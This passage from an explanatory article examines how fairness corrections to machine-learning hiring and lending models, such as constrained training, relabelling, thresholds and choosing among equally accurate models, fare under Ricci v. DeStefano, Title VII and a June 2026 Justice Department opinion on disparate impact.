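On the credit data, the constraint made both accuracy and parity worse. Lipton and colleagues explain that this training method only approximates the constraint, so some of the poor results come from the method rather than from group-blindness itself. A better method could get closer to the results of the thresholds, but their proof shows that it could never beat them.

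### Neural networks that infer sex to equalise outcomes

The hair-length example is invented, and a real neural network might instead equalise outcomes by learning to ignore sex. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks do this. They took nine yes-or-no attributes from the CelebA photographs, such as smiling, young and male, and trained networks to predict each one with each of the other eight as the protected attribute, which makes 72 combinations.

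For each combination, they trained twelve networks with different penalties on the gap in selection rates. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to recover the protected attribute from the activity in its last internal layer. If the networks had learned to ignore the attribute, a stronger penalty would have made the attribute harder to recover.

In 71 of the 72 combinations, the attribute instead became easier to recover as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks predicted whether a person was "attractive", a stronger penalty raised the accuracy of recovering sex by more than 8 points, to 98%.

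The researchers found the same pattern with a method that changes the labels instead of adding a penalty. It relabels the most promising rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted, and the least promising accepted members of the other group as rejected, until the two groups' acceptance rates in the training data are closer.

A network can encode sex without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues also built a model that uses sex explicitly. One part, *f*, scores the person for the task, and another part, *g*, estimates the person's sex. The final score is

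*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *a*₁*g*(*x*) + *a*₂

If *g* is 1 for men and 0 for women and *a*₁ is −0.2, a man needs a score 0.2 higher than a woman does. The model therefore applies group-specific thresholds based on inferred sex. The researchers could merge the two parts into a single network with the same structure as an ordinary one.

On some tasks, this model's decisions closely matched those of the networks trained with a penalty. The researchers could also identify people whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted if their apparent sex had been different. They concluded that such networks commit disparate treatment, even though sex is not given to them as an input.

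This is better evidence than the recovery test alone, but it comes from photographs, which usually make a person's sex obvious. A model that works from a table of loan data may have less information to infer it from. Lohaus and colleagues also don't expect the result to hold for methods that train a network to keep no information about the protected attribute, although such methods usually lose more accuracy. The activation edit by Karvonen and Marks also removes that information instead of adding to it.

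### What *Ricci v. DeStefano* prohibits

The main US case on corrections of this kind is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. White candidates did better than the others, and no Black candidate scored high enough for the posts then open. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody.

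The Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment because it acted on the race of those who passed. An employer may act on race in this way only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A gap in scores is not enough by itself. The city would also have needed strong evidence that the examinations were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

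New Haven cancelled the test results for everyone, including the Black and Hispanic firefighters who had passed. A correction can therefore be disparate treatment even if it applies the same rule to every applicant. An employer that scores its current applicants, sees that few Black applicants pass and switches to another model would be in much the same position as the city.

Correcting a model before anyone applies is easier to defend. The Court said that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim relied on this distinction in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), and Lipton and colleagues agree that constrained training resembles the advance design that *Ricci* permits. The findings of Lohaus and colleagues weaken that comparison, because a test that guesses each candidate's sex and adjusts the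 score isn't neutral, however early the employer designed it.

The timing makes no difference for separate thresholds. A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the ban applies even to affirmative action, and that EU law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination.

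### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department took a stricter view of corrections than the Supreme Court had in *Ricci*. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) in response to a question from the chair of the EEOC. The opinion holds that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race.

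Under one sentence that matters especially for developers, even race-neutral actions count as intentional discrimination when they are "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On that view, replacing a model to hire more Black applicants discriminates against the applicants of other races who lose out, even if the new model has no access to race.

The authorities the opinion cites for that sentence support it only indirectly, and neither case involved a private employer choosing a test. One is a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights, which concerned government decisions. The other is Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to review a Virginia school's admissions policy, which an appeals court had upheld. The policy ignored race but, according to its challengers, was meant to change the school's racial mix.

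*Ricci* supports the opinion better, because the Court held New Haven's action unlawful even though it was neutral in form. But the candidates in that case had already taken the test, and the Court expressly allowed for race-conscious design before a test is given, an exception that the opinion's sentence doesn't include.

The opinion follows Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the EEOC to remove disparate impact claims from its enforcement work. Federal agencies customarily follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. It also does not protect employers from private lawsuits or from states that enforce their own disparate impact laws, according to Bloomberg Government's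 *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The opinion does not address disparate impact claims based on age, which are the basis of the collective action against Workday.

Federal agencies have since acted on the opinion:

- At the end of June, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, with effect from July 6. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).
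- On July 31, the federal government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its own hiring rules. These 1978 guidelines tell employers how to justify a test that selects some groups less often. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* expects little practical effect on private employers.
- The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

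Applicants who lose out because of a correction can also sue on their own. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts may not demand more proof from plaintiffs who belong to a majority group. A White man who is rejected by a corrected model can therefore use the *McDonnell Douglas* steps on the same terms as anyone else. The EEOC's chair has encouraged White men to bring such cases against diversity programs.

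### The case for race-aware design

Kim made the main argument on the other side in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Developers who want to prevent racial bias have to take race into account somewhere, if only to measure the bias. Many scholars assumed that this was discrimination against White people and tried to justify it as affirmative action. Kim argues that a court should first ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone.

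Building a model involves many choices, such as which outcome to predict, which records to include and which features to use. None of these has a single correct answer, so no applicant is entitled to the first model a developer builds. Kim argues that if a developer learns that past managers underrated Black employees and stops using their ratings as labels, White applicants lose only an unfair advantage they had no right to.

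This argument is strongest when the correction removes a known error. The developer then has a reason for the correction that doesn't depend on the final racial balance, even though the balance will probably change. The argument also fits *Feeney*, since the developer adopts the new model in spite of its effect on White applicants and not because of it. The argument is weaker when the developer found no error and kept adjusting the model until the selection rates matched.

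*Ricci* is an obstacle in either case, because the city lost even though the firefighters had no right to be promoted. Kim's answer has to rely on timing. The firefighters had studied for a particular test and taken it, whereas future applicants have not relied on a model that the employer hasn't yet adopted. Courts have not settled whether this difference is enough to distinguish *Ricci* when an employer updates its model every few months and uses the results from one round of applicants to design the model for the next.

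### Choosing between equally accurate models

A developer may be able to reduce a gap without giving up any accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. Two models each make 40 mistakes:

| Model | Qualified men rejected | Unqualified men hired | Qualified women rejected | Unqualified women hired | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
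| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Two hiring models, A and B, are both 80% accurate, but A selects women at 60% of the men's rate and B selects them at the same rate as men. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases like this, where equally accurate models make different decisions. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Pauline Kim and three others, argues that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy nearly always exists and that companies should have to look for one.

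These alternatives already matter in disparate impact cases, where an employer that shows its test is job-related can still lose if the plaintiff identifies an equally effective test with a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues examine what should count as such an alternative. Their first result shows that data the plaintiff has already seen can mislead. A rule could select exactly the qualified people in the employer's old records and everyone in the new applicant pool. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap on the new, but no employer could use it. A court therefore has to judge how an alternative would perform on future applicants, and Laufer and colleagues think this requires a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers.

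They also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap and no loss of performance is computationally intractable in general. This matters less in practice, because a company only has to find a better model, not the best one. When they generated alternative models at random and tested them on new data, some had smaller gaps with no loss of performance. How much the gap can shrink this way depends on the size of the groups and on how many people in each are qualified.

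Under the 2026 opinion, plaintiffs can still argue that the employer had an alternative, but it is harder for them to win. The alternative must serve the employer's purposes "just as well", including on cost, and if it is reasonably debatable whether it does, the employer's judgement prevails. If the parties measure effectiveness by how closely a model's predictions match biased labels, a fairer model will usually fail that test.

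Under the opinion, an employer with models A and B may also be accused of discrimination whichever it uses. If it knows about B and keeps A, its refusal to switch can support an inference that it meant to discriminate. If it switches to B because B selects more women, or in a racial example more Black applicants, the opinion's sentence about neutral actions suggests that it has discriminated against the people who lose out. The opinion doesn't explain how to avoid both problems. An employer would be safer if it could show another reason for switching, such as evidence that A wrongly rejected qualified women.

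### Legal exposure of common corrections

The table ranks the usual corrections by how likely they are to count as disparate treatment in US hiring. Few courts have ruled on corrected models, so except for the ban on separate cutoffs, the ranking is a judgement based on *Ricci*, the statute and the 2026 opinion.

| Correction | What the employer does with race or sex | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Measures how decisions differ | Lowest |
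| Relabelling with race and sex hidden | Keeps them out of the new labels | Low |
| Choosing among equally accurate models before use | Compares selection rates, then applies one model to everyone | Disputed |
| Constrained training, or relabelling to equalise rates | Lets them shape the model's weights | High if the model infers them |
| Group-specific thresholds | Changes the score an applicant needs | Highest |

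An audit is hard to call disparate treatment because it changes nobody's result. Bloomberg Government reports that labour economists have had fewer new clients for broad audits in recent years, but that they and employment lawyers still advise employers to monitor their tests. Some employers now also ask how their practices affect White men. Auditing still carries a risk, because an employer that learns that race changes its model's decisions and does nothing may have adopted those decisions knowingly.

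Relabelling means different things in the second and fourth rows. A panel that reassesses old applications without seeing race or sex tries to correct each label, and it may leave a gap between groups if the gap reflects real differences. The relabelling that Lohaus and colleagues tested changes labels because of the person's group until the groups' rates are close enough. It resembles constrained training in purpose and, on their evidence, in its effect on the network.

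A developer who uses either method can check before deployment whether the model infers protected attributes. The recovery test shows whether the constraint has made sex or race easier to recover from the model, and comparing individual decisions before and after the constraint is applied shows which applicants it hurt. If they include well-qualified women whose applications resemble men's, as in the hair-length simulation, the employer could face claims from those women as well as from men.

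The 1991 amendment leaves little room to defend group-specific thresholds in hiring. Employers have sometimes defended other preferences under *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which allowed certain voluntary affirmative action plans. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines did not overturn those decisions. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, suggests that later rulings have undermined them. No separate statute covers lenders' cutoff scores, but a lender that approves Black applicants at a lower score classifies them expressly by race, and under *Manhart* neither good intentions nor better statistics would excuse that.
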